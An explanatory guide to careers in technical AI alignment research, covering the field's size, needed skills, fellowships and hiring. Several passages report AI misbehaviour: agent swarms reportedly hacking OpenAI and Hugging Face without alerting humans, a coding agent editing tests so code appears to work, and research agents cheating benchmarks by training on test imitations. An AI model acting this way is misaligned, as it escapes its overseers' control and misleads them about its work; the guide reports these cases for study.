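# Careers in technical AI alignment research: skills, employers and the case against joining a company's safety team

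## What is technical alignment research, and how many people do it?

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work that aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. The people who do it work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, and some are funded by independent grants. Most of them study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly afterwards, but it is still small. One detailed count found about 600 full-time technical staff worldwide in 2025, but it covered a wider field that includes alignment.

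### The meaning of alignment

An AI system is aligned to the extent that its behaviour matches human intentions, values and goals. Singh stresses in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that an aligned system does what people meant, rather than simply carrying out an instruction to the letter.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed a failure involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that swarms of these agents worked together to hack OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share software and AI models, without alerting any human. The agents were capable, but they used their abilities for something that nobody at OpenAI had approved, which researchers call misaligned behaviour.

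In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned but was still very worried about their successors. Supervision is part of the difficulty, because people overseeing a system much more capable than they are may no longer be able to follow its reasoning or notice when its behaviour departs from what they wanted. Singh reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree.

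Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, build them in two main stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and in doing so acquires most of its general knowledge and command of language. In post-training, the company trains the network further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming, until it works as an assistant or an agent.

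### Where alignment research stops

Alignment research is one part of technical AI safety, which also covers dangers that arise when a model does exactly what its user wants, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Training models to refuse such requests, testing whether they know enough to be dangerous, and protecting them from theft are all safety work that would matter even if the models had no wrong goals. Work on "control" is a borderline case. It aims to stop a model from causing harm even if its training has left it misaligned, for example by having a second system watch what it does.

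AI governance is a separate occupation from technical alignment research, although people move between the two. It deals with laws, standards, company policies and international agreements, and its practitioners include lawyers, policy analysts and campaigners. Technical staff supply some of what they need. For example, a rule requiring companies to test for a dangerous ability is of little use until someone has built a working test.

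The boundary with capabilities work is much harder to draw. Capabilities are what a system is able to do, as opposed to whether it does what people intend. A researcher could in principle improve either one alone, but a single change often improves both. For example, a coding agent might fail to fix a bug and edit the test so that the program appears to work. Training the model not to do this makes it better aligned and also makes it a better product. The methods also overlap. Much alignment work at companies takes place in post-training, with tools such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The same tools make a model more useful to customers.

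The overlap also has a commercial reason. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career guide written largely in 2023, argues that a practical safety method must leave a system useful enough to compete with less safe ones. A researcher who accepts this has to care about performance from the start. For similar reasons, the critics Halberstadt answers in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) hold that alignment work on current models speeds up the companies that employ the researchers.

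### Kinds of work

Most technical alignment research falls somewhere between experiments on existing AI systems (empirical work) and reasoning about future ones (theoretical work).

Experiments on models make up a large share of the research. A researcher alters a model's training or instructions and measures how its behaviour changes. Some groups produce a model with a known fault, such as a tendency to deceive, so they can study how the fault arises and whether a proposed remedy removes it. They call this a "model organism" of misalignment, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Others look for ways to supervise a system on questions whose answers a person cannot easily check. In "debate", for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges between them.

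Interpretability researchers try to describe a neural network's internal calculations in terms that people can understand, partly in the hope of detecting a bad intention that the model's answers do not reveal. 80,000 Hours cites one study of how AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess, and another that searched language models for knowledge without relying on human-labelled answers.

Evaluations are tests, and two kinds are easily confused. Some measure whether a model is capable of doing something dangerous, and these belong to the wider safety field. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran this kind of evaluation on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others measure whether a model would behave harmfully in a realistic situation, which is alignment research in the strict sense.

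Theorists work mainly with mathematics and careful argument. They look for properties that a safe learning algorithm should have, and then for algorithms with those properties or ways to check whether a given system has them. One well-known problem, "eliciting latent knowledge", is how to train a system to report truthfully what it knows when its trainers cannot verify the answer.

People in the field disagree sharply about which of these approaches will work. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that, whichever approach they choose, they will probably find somebody who thinks it is useless.

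Jobs also differ by role. Research leads propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, while contributors carry out the research. In empirical work, contributors are often software engineers and need to be very good at programming. Leads spend less time on code and depend more on theoretical understanding and "research taste", the ability to pick questions worth studying and scope them well without constant guidance. There are fewer jobs in theoretical research, especially for contributors.

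### The size of the field

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents worked in technical AI safety in 2022. His later estimate, in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), was about 600, plus roughly 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Both technical figures cover safety broadly, including security and misuse, so the number of alignment researchers must be lower.

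For the second estimate, McAleese found organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool. McAleese then looked at each organisation's website, team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess at how many full-time staff it had. The first version of the table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. The corrected list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 people between them.

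A rise from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of about 26 per cent a year. McAleese fitted a curve that gives 21 per cent, but assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it was founded. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in that year, which is surely wrong. The error inflates the early totals and makes the growth look slower than it was.

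McAleese also gives each organisation a single label, so the list is only a rough guide to who does what. For example, all 40 people at Anthropic appear under interpretability, although the company does other safety research. Groups labelled as interpretability have about 120 people in total. Three organisations that specialise in evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, have 100 between them. Active groups labelled as theory or "agent foundations" (the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers) have about a dozen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in the table, ended its technical work in 2024 and now appears in the list of non-technical organisations as an advocacy group.

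The total's omissions probably matter more than its errors. One academic objected in the comments that McAleese had in effect counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many university researchers work on the same problems under other names, and the critic suspected that Chinese institutes and "responsible AI" centres in the United States were missing too. McAleese accepted the main point. A language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment methods and half on ordinary benchmarks does not appear in the figures. The 2022 estimate included about 80 independent researchers, academics and others outside the named organisations, but the 2025 table has no row for them. The total also includes some people it shouldn't, since not everyone employed by a safety organisation does research. For example, MATS, which runs a fellowship, is listed with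 20 people. The critic expected the omissions to outweigh this overcounting, and that seems right.

The other large gap in McAleese's count is company staff. It lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and McAleese tried to include only teams that work on technical safety full time. That would exclude an engineer in a general post-training group who spends much of the year making a model more honest.

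There does not seem to be a full recount for 2026. Extrapolating from the total of 604 at 21 to 26 per cent growth a year gives roughly 730 to 760 people by September 2026. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a newer count, covering only companies, in a column that Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, had searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, three times McAleese's figure for the company.

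Much of the difference comes from definitions. Glass.ai included security staff, people who work on the mental-health effects of chatbots, fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the count too low, and none would supply a better one. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams, which may well be true but can't be checked from outside. Replacing McAleese's count of 85 people at three of these companies (he did not list xAI) with Glass.ai's 373 raises the total for the field from about 600 to about 890.

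A stricter definition gives a much smaller number. In June, Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) pointed out in *PSA* that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. They could name the Alignment Research Center (a small theory nonprofit), probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. They described most of the remaining work as indirect, including capability evaluations, control, risk assessment and policy, but did not call it a mistake.

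Several commenters found this too narrow. One guessed that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work", including those who study how to supervise models at scale or how honesty carries over from training to new situations. The disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will transfer. Sceptics argue that today's easy successes depend on the models being weak, so a method's success on a current chatbot is little evidence that it will work on a system that can outwit its supervisors. Another commenter separated two goals that are often both called "alignment". One is to find a method that works at any level of capability. The other is to find a method that works on the first superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. The second would plausibly be enough and might be much easier, and if so, much of the current work on ordinary models is relevant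 to the problem.

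## What skills and backgrounds does the work call for?

The skills a newcomer needs depend partly on which side of that disagreement they take. People who expect lessons from current models to carry over mostly run experiments and need to be good at software. People who doubt it often turn to theory, which takes more mathematics. Either way, a quantitative background is close to essential, though it need not be in computer science. AI agents now do a good deal of the programming, so employers put more weight than before on judgement about what to study, the ability to check results and experience of managing people.

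### Engineering, mathematics and research taste

Experimenters usually program in Python, often with PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. 80,000 Hours recommends calculus, linear algebra and probability, but considers them much less important than programming and practical machine learning. The forum guide *how to be an ai safety research engineer* lists more specific tools, including Git (which tracks changes to code), Docker (which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine), Inspect (a toolkit for evaluations) and TransformerLens (a toolkit for interpretability).

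Someone who knows these tools can run a small project alone. Frontier AI companies ask for more, because their code is so large that a competent developer can get lost in it. Employers that the fellowship organisation MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 wanted people who could quickly find their way around a large existing codebase and tell a throwaway script from a program that colleagues would depend on for years.

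Theorists need less engineering skill and more knowledge of the alignment problem itself. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center was open to hiring theorists with no research background. It looked for creativity, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and evidence that the applicant had already thought hard about alignment. It also looked for experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or making vague concepts precise. An older forum guide, *AGI safety career advice*, advises even theorists to work with models regularly, and warns junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it leads to code or a theorem.

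Experimental design matters in every branch. If a model scores higher on an honesty test after training, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise that kind of test. A good researcher anticipates the second possibility and holds back a different test to check for it. Writing matters too, since other people have to understand a result before they can use or criticise it. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, asked more than ten hiring managers what they needed. They described a research lead who can scope a question, choose a method, organise the work and explain the findings to very different audiences.

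MATS Research calls research taste perhaps the most essential skill, and the most elusive. It is also the hardest to test in an interview, because a researcher who lacks it can produce equally good papers with the help of a good supervisor.

### Three tests of fit

80,000 Hours offers newcomers three rough tests. A strong software engineer can apply for experimental contributor jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning. Someone who could get into one of the ten best PhD programmes in machine learning is on track to become a research lead. A very strong mathematician or theoretical computer scientist will probably suit theoretical research.

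Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to meet anyone who needed only a few weeks' work to add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

These standards predate capable coding agents and are now less useful. In 2023, reproducing a paper was good evidence that someone could program, understood the method and would persist through weeks of failure. An agent can now write much of the code, so the same achievement is weaker evidence about the person. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said some companies had begun to let candidates use AI in coding interviews because people in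 these jobs use it all the time. MATS itself still gave some applicants a programming test that checks for AI use, but was looking for a replacement.

Engineering skill still matters because someone has to notice when a coding agent writes bad code. MATS Research's interviewees said that senior engineers get far more out of these agents than junior ones do. Senior engineers recognise a poor design and send it back, while juniors often accept whatever the agent produces and end up with tangled code that someone has to rewrite. Strong software engineers are still employable, but "strong" now refers more to architectural judgement than to speed. BlueDot's hiring managers wanted engineers who could turn vague requirements in an unfamiliar setting into a working system.

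The doctoral test was meant only as a guide to who might lead research, and it would be much too strict as a condition of entry. Kidd said that about 15 per cent of MATS fellows already had a PhD, 20 per cent had no bachelor's degree, and their median age was 27. A fellowship is not a job, but MATS had 446 alumni by then, working across most of the field's organisations. Larkin (2026) found in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that most funded programmes open to outsiders require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning.

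### When a PhD helps

According to 80,000 Hours, the main benefit of a PhD is practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda. The great majority of research leads have a PhD, and professors need one. Many theorists outside universities also have one, though employers do not always require it. The case for a PhD is much weaker for contributors to experimental work, since a job in software or machine-learning engineering often teaches the relevant skills faster. Contributors can also become leads without the degree, and the two roles have become less distinct at some large companies.

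A PhD takes four to six years, and many students find it isolating. How much they learn depends heavily on their supervisor. Because a supervisor's quality is hard to judge from outside, 80,000 Hours suggests asking their current and former students frank questions. Students can also get stuck with a topic that has little to do with alignment. Admission to one of the top 20 machine-learning programmes probably requires a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference. Applicants with those papers already have some of the experience that employers want.

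Kidd still thinks staying in academia for a PhD is a strong option for many people. Fellows who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better on average than those without it. This is some evidence for his view, although a PhD is only one way to get that experience.

80,000 Hours argued in its career guide that the arrival date of transformative AI should not much affect the decision to pursue a degree. It reasoned that personal fit matters more, that students can do useful research during the degree, and that they can drop out if they learn that time is short. The guide had in mind AI that might transform society by the end of the 2030s. On 30 November 2026 the organisation's podcast host, Rodriguez, gave very different advice in *It's still up to us in 2027*, asking listeners who think superintelligence may be only a year or two away to apply for AI safety jobs before Christmas.

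Someone who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 will finish between 2031 and 2033. In January 2026 Kidd, relying mainly on forecasting sites, gave 2033 as a central estimate for when AI will match people across most intellectual work, with about a 20 per cent chance of this by 2028. On that forecast, the degree ends about when its value becomes doubtful, and on Rodriguez's it ends years too late. A PhD makes sense for a student who can do useful alignment research from the first or second year and is willing to leave early. It is hard to justify as a credential for later use for anyone who shares Rodriguez's expectations.

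### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Degrees and programming tests are poor guides to what a person will do in a research team. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 MATS study by yams, Jones and colleagues, tried to describe this, and many people in the field still use it. In the winter and spring of that year, MATS staff conducted 31 interviews, lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. The study sorted researchers into three types.

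- **Connectors** are conceptual thinkers who link theoretical arguments about AI with experiments, and who often start new lines of research. Buck Shlegeris, known for work on AI control, is one of the examples.
- **Iterators** are strong experimenters who work in quick cycles, using each result to choose the next test. The main example is Ethan Perez, who mentors researchers at Anthropic.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects or at communicating. Research managers at MATS are typical.

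Few people fit one type perfectly, and experienced researchers tend to pick up the strengths of all three. Employers' preferences were clearer.

| Employer | Whom they most wanted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators, then Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators |
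| Funders of independent research | Iterators, then Connectors |
| Universities | Iterators, with more interest in Connectors than companies or small organisations had |

Company teams had a long backlog of experiments and wanted people to work through it. Small organisations usually form around one Connector's idea, so they had little use for a second Connector, but they needed managers as they approached 20 staff. Funders saw plenty of talented applicants for independent grants, but wanted more proposals within established research directions and fewer speculative new ones. One interviewee complained that there were many "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

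The interviews were anonymous, and yams and colleagues reported a "distilled consensus" without counts, so a reader cannot tell whether five people held a given view or twenty-five. In a comment, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were that team's most important hire and that the study undervalued research engineers. A co-author replied that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team whose most urgent need is a manager can still need far more Iterators than managers. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

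Another commenter raised the more serious objection, that asking existing organisations about Connectors is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The employers in the sample have little use for someone who would found a new organisation, however valuable that organisation might be, and the authors had deliberately said little about founders. The low demand for Connectors is good evidence that few jobs are open to them, but only weak evidence that the field doesn't need them.

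### The shortage of supervisors

MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Fewer interviews covered governance than technical work. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It also stands to benefit from one of the conclusions, that fellowships like its own play a crucial part in hiring.

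The main finding was that organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors. Money alone does not solve this, because a senior researcher can guide only a limited number of people before the quality of the work falls. Employers respond by hiring only those who need very little guidance. This leaves juniors with fewer places to become senior, which presumably prolongs the shortage. A few larger organisations, by contrast, had the capacity to supervise more people but could not get internal approval for the posts.

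Fast growth makes the strain worse. Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. He believed one manager there had as many as 18 people reporting to them, and that managers at OpenAI had between 10 and 20. Employers in this position ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether they could soon manage others.

This was a change from 2024. MATS had begun its first study to test the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders, which yams and colleagues found only partly true. Medium-sized organisations did want more leadership, but they often needed people skills more than another person with a research vision. Some interviewees had noticed that people with a strong vision were seldom willing to compromise.

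A research manager helps researchers plan their projects, sort out problems and meet the right people, while somebody else sets the scientific direction. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, which draws on a conversation with Kidd, describes these posts as a substantial bottleneck. They require some familiarity with the research as well as management experience, and most people who care about AI safety would prefer to do research themselves. A good research manager need not be a great researcher. Project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well, and people who have run teams of 30 or more could be valuable at a leading organisation even with little direct experience of AI.

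Such managers can take over much, but not all, of senior researchers' work. A former executive coach can notice that a junior researcher has been stuck for three weeks, but it usually takes another researcher to tell them that the experiment could never have answered the question.

### What AI agents do to the demand for skills

In MATS's 2025 interviews, some teams at frontier AI companies said that within three years AI had completely changed how they worked. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior staff to run experiments and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

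The best figures on how much research work AI agents can do come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own researchers. It covers all the company's research, including safety. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

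Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. They completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Across the broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, success rates ranged from 69 per cent for communication to 43 per cent for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58 per cent. Difficult engineering is therefore still a useful skill. The figures are a loose guide to the agents' progress, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and may have chosen differently in October than in March.

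According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), some OpenAI researchers said that the company's agents lacked research taste and produced sloppy work that needed close review. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every main idea behind the company's two latest models. Even so, 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

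An experiment from August 2026 suggests that the advantage has already gone in some areas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five AI agents to correct faults in small language models. The ten faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise their own method.

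The researchers' ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that Chen and colleagues gave a human idea as a starting point did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The people had to submit a method without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates its quality. More importantly, good benchmarks for all ten faults already existed. Chen and colleagues propose that a person choose or build the benchmark, agents search for methods that do well on it, and people refine what the agents find.

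Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why the work might divide in that way in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where anyone competent can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the result implies is fuzzy. Alignment has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they prove. In the early stages of automation, people therefore still set the targets, decide whether a result will hold outside the laboratory, and judge whether the evidence as a whole is good enough.

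Cotton-Barratt (2026) similarly argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of an experimental project, and that it is difficult to automate because there is no clear signal of progress. Mathematical skill may be easier to automate than one might expect. Proving a theorem is a well-defined task, so the ability to choose what to prove may stay scarce for longer than the ability to prove it.

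People are not necessarily especially good at fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. For now, people keep these tasks largely because nobody has a reliable way to check an agent's answers.

Forecasts differ on which type of researcher will gain most. A majority of the technical organisations in MATS's 2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over day-to-day experiments. Kidd, speaking shortly afterwards, thought Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after within a year or two. Neither forecast has much of a track record. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, a member of the MATS team replied that they had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound. The team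 member added that companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly ones who also had some of a Connector's originality or "extreme research taste". Becoming that kind of Iterator seems the safest aim for a newcomer, because Iterators are still the people most organisations are hiring.

### An illustration: one experiment in 2023 and in 2026

In this example, which uses rough timings, two imaginary researchers want to know whether a small language model that has learned to stop agreeing with users' factual mistakes will also stop praising their bad essays.

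In 2023 a supervisor gives a junior researcher the question. The researcher spends two weeks reading the main papers and getting somebody else's training code to run, then two more writing and cleaning the training examples, and loses four days to a bug that cuts off long answers. After the first successful run, the model's score for resisting mistaken users is excellent, but the researcher reads some of its answers and finds that it now contradicts everybody, including users who are right. At their weekly meeting the supervisor suggests adding examples in which the user is correct. Ten weeks after starting, the researcher has three training runs, a graph and a short write-up.

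In 2026 a researcher spends the first day on a two-page plan that defines flattery, names the tests the agents may use, sets aside one they may not see, and states what result would count as failure. The agents then do the preparation. For example, Karel D'Oosterlinck, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), has an agent read colleagues' discussions, collect useful pieces of their experimental code, write notes with links to the sources, and choose many of the technical settings.

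By the next morning the agents have trained 30 versions of the model, and the best has a nearly perfect score. The researcher reads 50 of its answers and finds the same fault as in 2023. Every user in the test was mistaken, so a model could get full marks by disagreeing with everyone. The researcher rewrites the test and starts again. Another high-scoring version turns out to have been trained on close imitations of the test questions. Chen and colleagues found real agents doing this and resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. They detected some kind of cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. The 2026 project takes six days, most of which the researcher spends on the plan, the test and the transcripts.

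A junior researcher in 2023 learned to distrust an excellent score by spending ten weeks on the details, but by 2026 researchers needed that suspicion from the start. In *Earning taste and judgment*, Osmani (2026) describes the same problem among software engineers, who used to acquire taste through thousands of routine tasks that agents now do. Junior posts may also become rarer. In July 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern for most tasks.

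In Kidd's view, younger researchers have one advantage in that many of them have used the new tools constantly since they appeared. But they now have to deliberately seek out the experience that routine work used to provide. 80,000 Hours suggests that would-be theorists spend between 10 and 100 hours reading about a single topic, then the same amount of time trying to come up with new ideas about it. This exercise could help experimenters too.

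## How do people get a first job in the field?

People new to alignment research usually gain experience through a series of short placements, each harder to get than the last. They study alone or take a course, finish a small project, and then apply for a fellowship, a paid, mentored research placement of a few months. They then apply for jobs with the resulting paper and a recommendation from their mentor. Experienced engineers and academics can skip some of these steps. Very few advertised jobs suit beginners, so competition for fellowships is intense. Most former fellows whose careers have been traced still work in AI safety, but there is no good evidence of how many would have done so without a fellowship.

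### From a first course to a job offer

MATS recommends BlueDot's introductory course for a general grounding in AI safety and the curriculum of ARENA, a training programme, for machine-learning engineering. Finishing a course is weak evidence that someone can do research, so the next step is to produce something that a stranger can inspect. Newcomers can do this at Apart Research's monthly online hackathons or through SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs them with a mentor for a first project. The result can be less formal than a journal article. In a 2024 MATS survey of its early alumni, the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work.

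The forum guide *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts SPAR at the second of three stages of readiness, and MATS and the AI companies' own fellowships at the third. Its author calls this ranking partly "vibes based", but some careers follow the same order. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, studied AI hardware with one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on ways to verify what AI developers are doing.

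Full-time fellowships test their applicants at length. MATS starts with a general application that includes two long written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental work who pass this stage may then have to take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Next, applicants choose mentors, who often interview them and set their own tests. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, sets one that takes about 12 hours. Finally, mentors and applicants rank each other, and MATS matches them. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, applicants may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a test explicitly allows it.

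References from known researchers matter a lot. MATS asks for two referees and contacts them only if the applicant passes the first stage. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts many AI safety groups, asks for at least two for its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* and encourages applicants to include someone from its network. This favours people who already know somebody in the field. For everyone else, a mentored first project is the most practical way to meet a referee.

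Employers often want to see a candidate do real work before they make an offer, so some set a paid test and others invite the candidate to work with the team for a trial period. MATS runs a separate Residency programme for up to 30 people a year and gives shortlisted applicants either an interview or a paid work test.

A fellowship can serve as a long work trial. Michael Chen worked with METR during the Astra Fellowship and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research mentored Aryan Bhatt, who now runs a team there. Both examples come from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, which naturally features successes. Anthropic reports that more than 35 per cent of past fellows in its own programme later joined the company full time to work on AI safety. Applicants who can choose between mentors should therefore consider whether they would like to work for the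 mentor's employer.

### The main fellowships

Five of the best-known technical fellowships offered these terms for their latest or next cohorts.

| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (winter 2027) | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US, £2,310 in the UK | About $15,000 a month |
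| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | A monthly stipend | API credits and other support |
| Astra (experimental stream) | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Up to $15,000 a month |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus travel and some housing costs | At least £2,500 in an earlier cohort |

Most of these terms come from the organisers: MATS, Anthropic, OpenAI, Constellation and Pivotal, which runs its fellowship in London. The figure for Anthropic's stipend comes from *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago page for graduate students. That stipend is about $16,700 a month, roughly twice Astra's and more than two and a half times MATS's, although MATS also provides housing and meals.

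Many fellows stay well beyond the initial period. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80 per cent of those who apply for one get it. According to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about 70 per cent of its recent fellows continued with funding for up to six months. An extension gives a fellow time to finish a paper and look for work, which is seldom possible in nine or twelve weeks.

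The two company programmes differ in how close fellows get to the company. At Anthropic, staff propose projects and fellows choose among them. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65 per cent have published work from their fellowship. Applicants should check which track they are applying for, because USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems and performance as well as AI safety and security. OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship in April as a pilot, running from September to the following February. Its fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work at Constellation, but they have no access to the company's internal systems. This rules out some experiments and means mentors learn less about how fellows would cope inside the company.

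MATS says it accepts about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. In an older forum comment, Kidd put the rate at about 15 per cent and said many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers. An unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, whose connection with MATS is unconfirmed, gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. That is 5.5 per cent, within MATS's range. Some smaller programmes are even harder to get into. The first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month programme in Cape Town, took 10 people, or about one applicant in a hundred, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

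A rejection is weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the work. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times before, and that earlier attempts don't count against them. It will open applications for its summer 2027 cohort on 17 December 2026.

### Direct entry for engineers and academics

Fellowships mainly serve people who cannot yet get the job they want. MATS pays modestly and is less prestigious than a full-time job at a group such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, so Kidd presumes that anyone who could get such a job would take it. He was replying to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit by an evaluation specialist from outside the field.

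Experienced software engineers are the most likely to get a job offer without doing a fellowship first, partly because they need less supervision, which is scarce in the field. A fellowship can even slow an engineer down. One machine-learning engineer told MATS in the 2024 survey that staying in their old job would plausibly have made them a better engineer, because its technical problems were harder. An engineer with no background in alignment could sensibly apply for jobs first and treat a fellowship as the fallback.

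Academics can also change their research topic without changing their employer. A doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher may already have papers and referees, and can use a first alignment project to show an employer that they are serious about the change. Some combine this with a fellowship. One respondent to the MATS survey took an idea from the programme back to a PhD at Imperial College London. Another paused a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's Anthropic team, which studies deliberately misaligned models.

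Recruiters also approach experienced people about jobs that are never advertised. 80,000 Hours, which does some headhunting, has counted 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it was not otherwise considering. It is hard to say how common direct entry is, because the surveys and datasets on careers in the field cover only people who did a fellowship.

### How few advertised jobs suit beginners

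AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only about four of them (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers. A job counted as early-career if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its description listed a requirement of no more than two years' experience. Another 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title, such as director or principal. Only 11 advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

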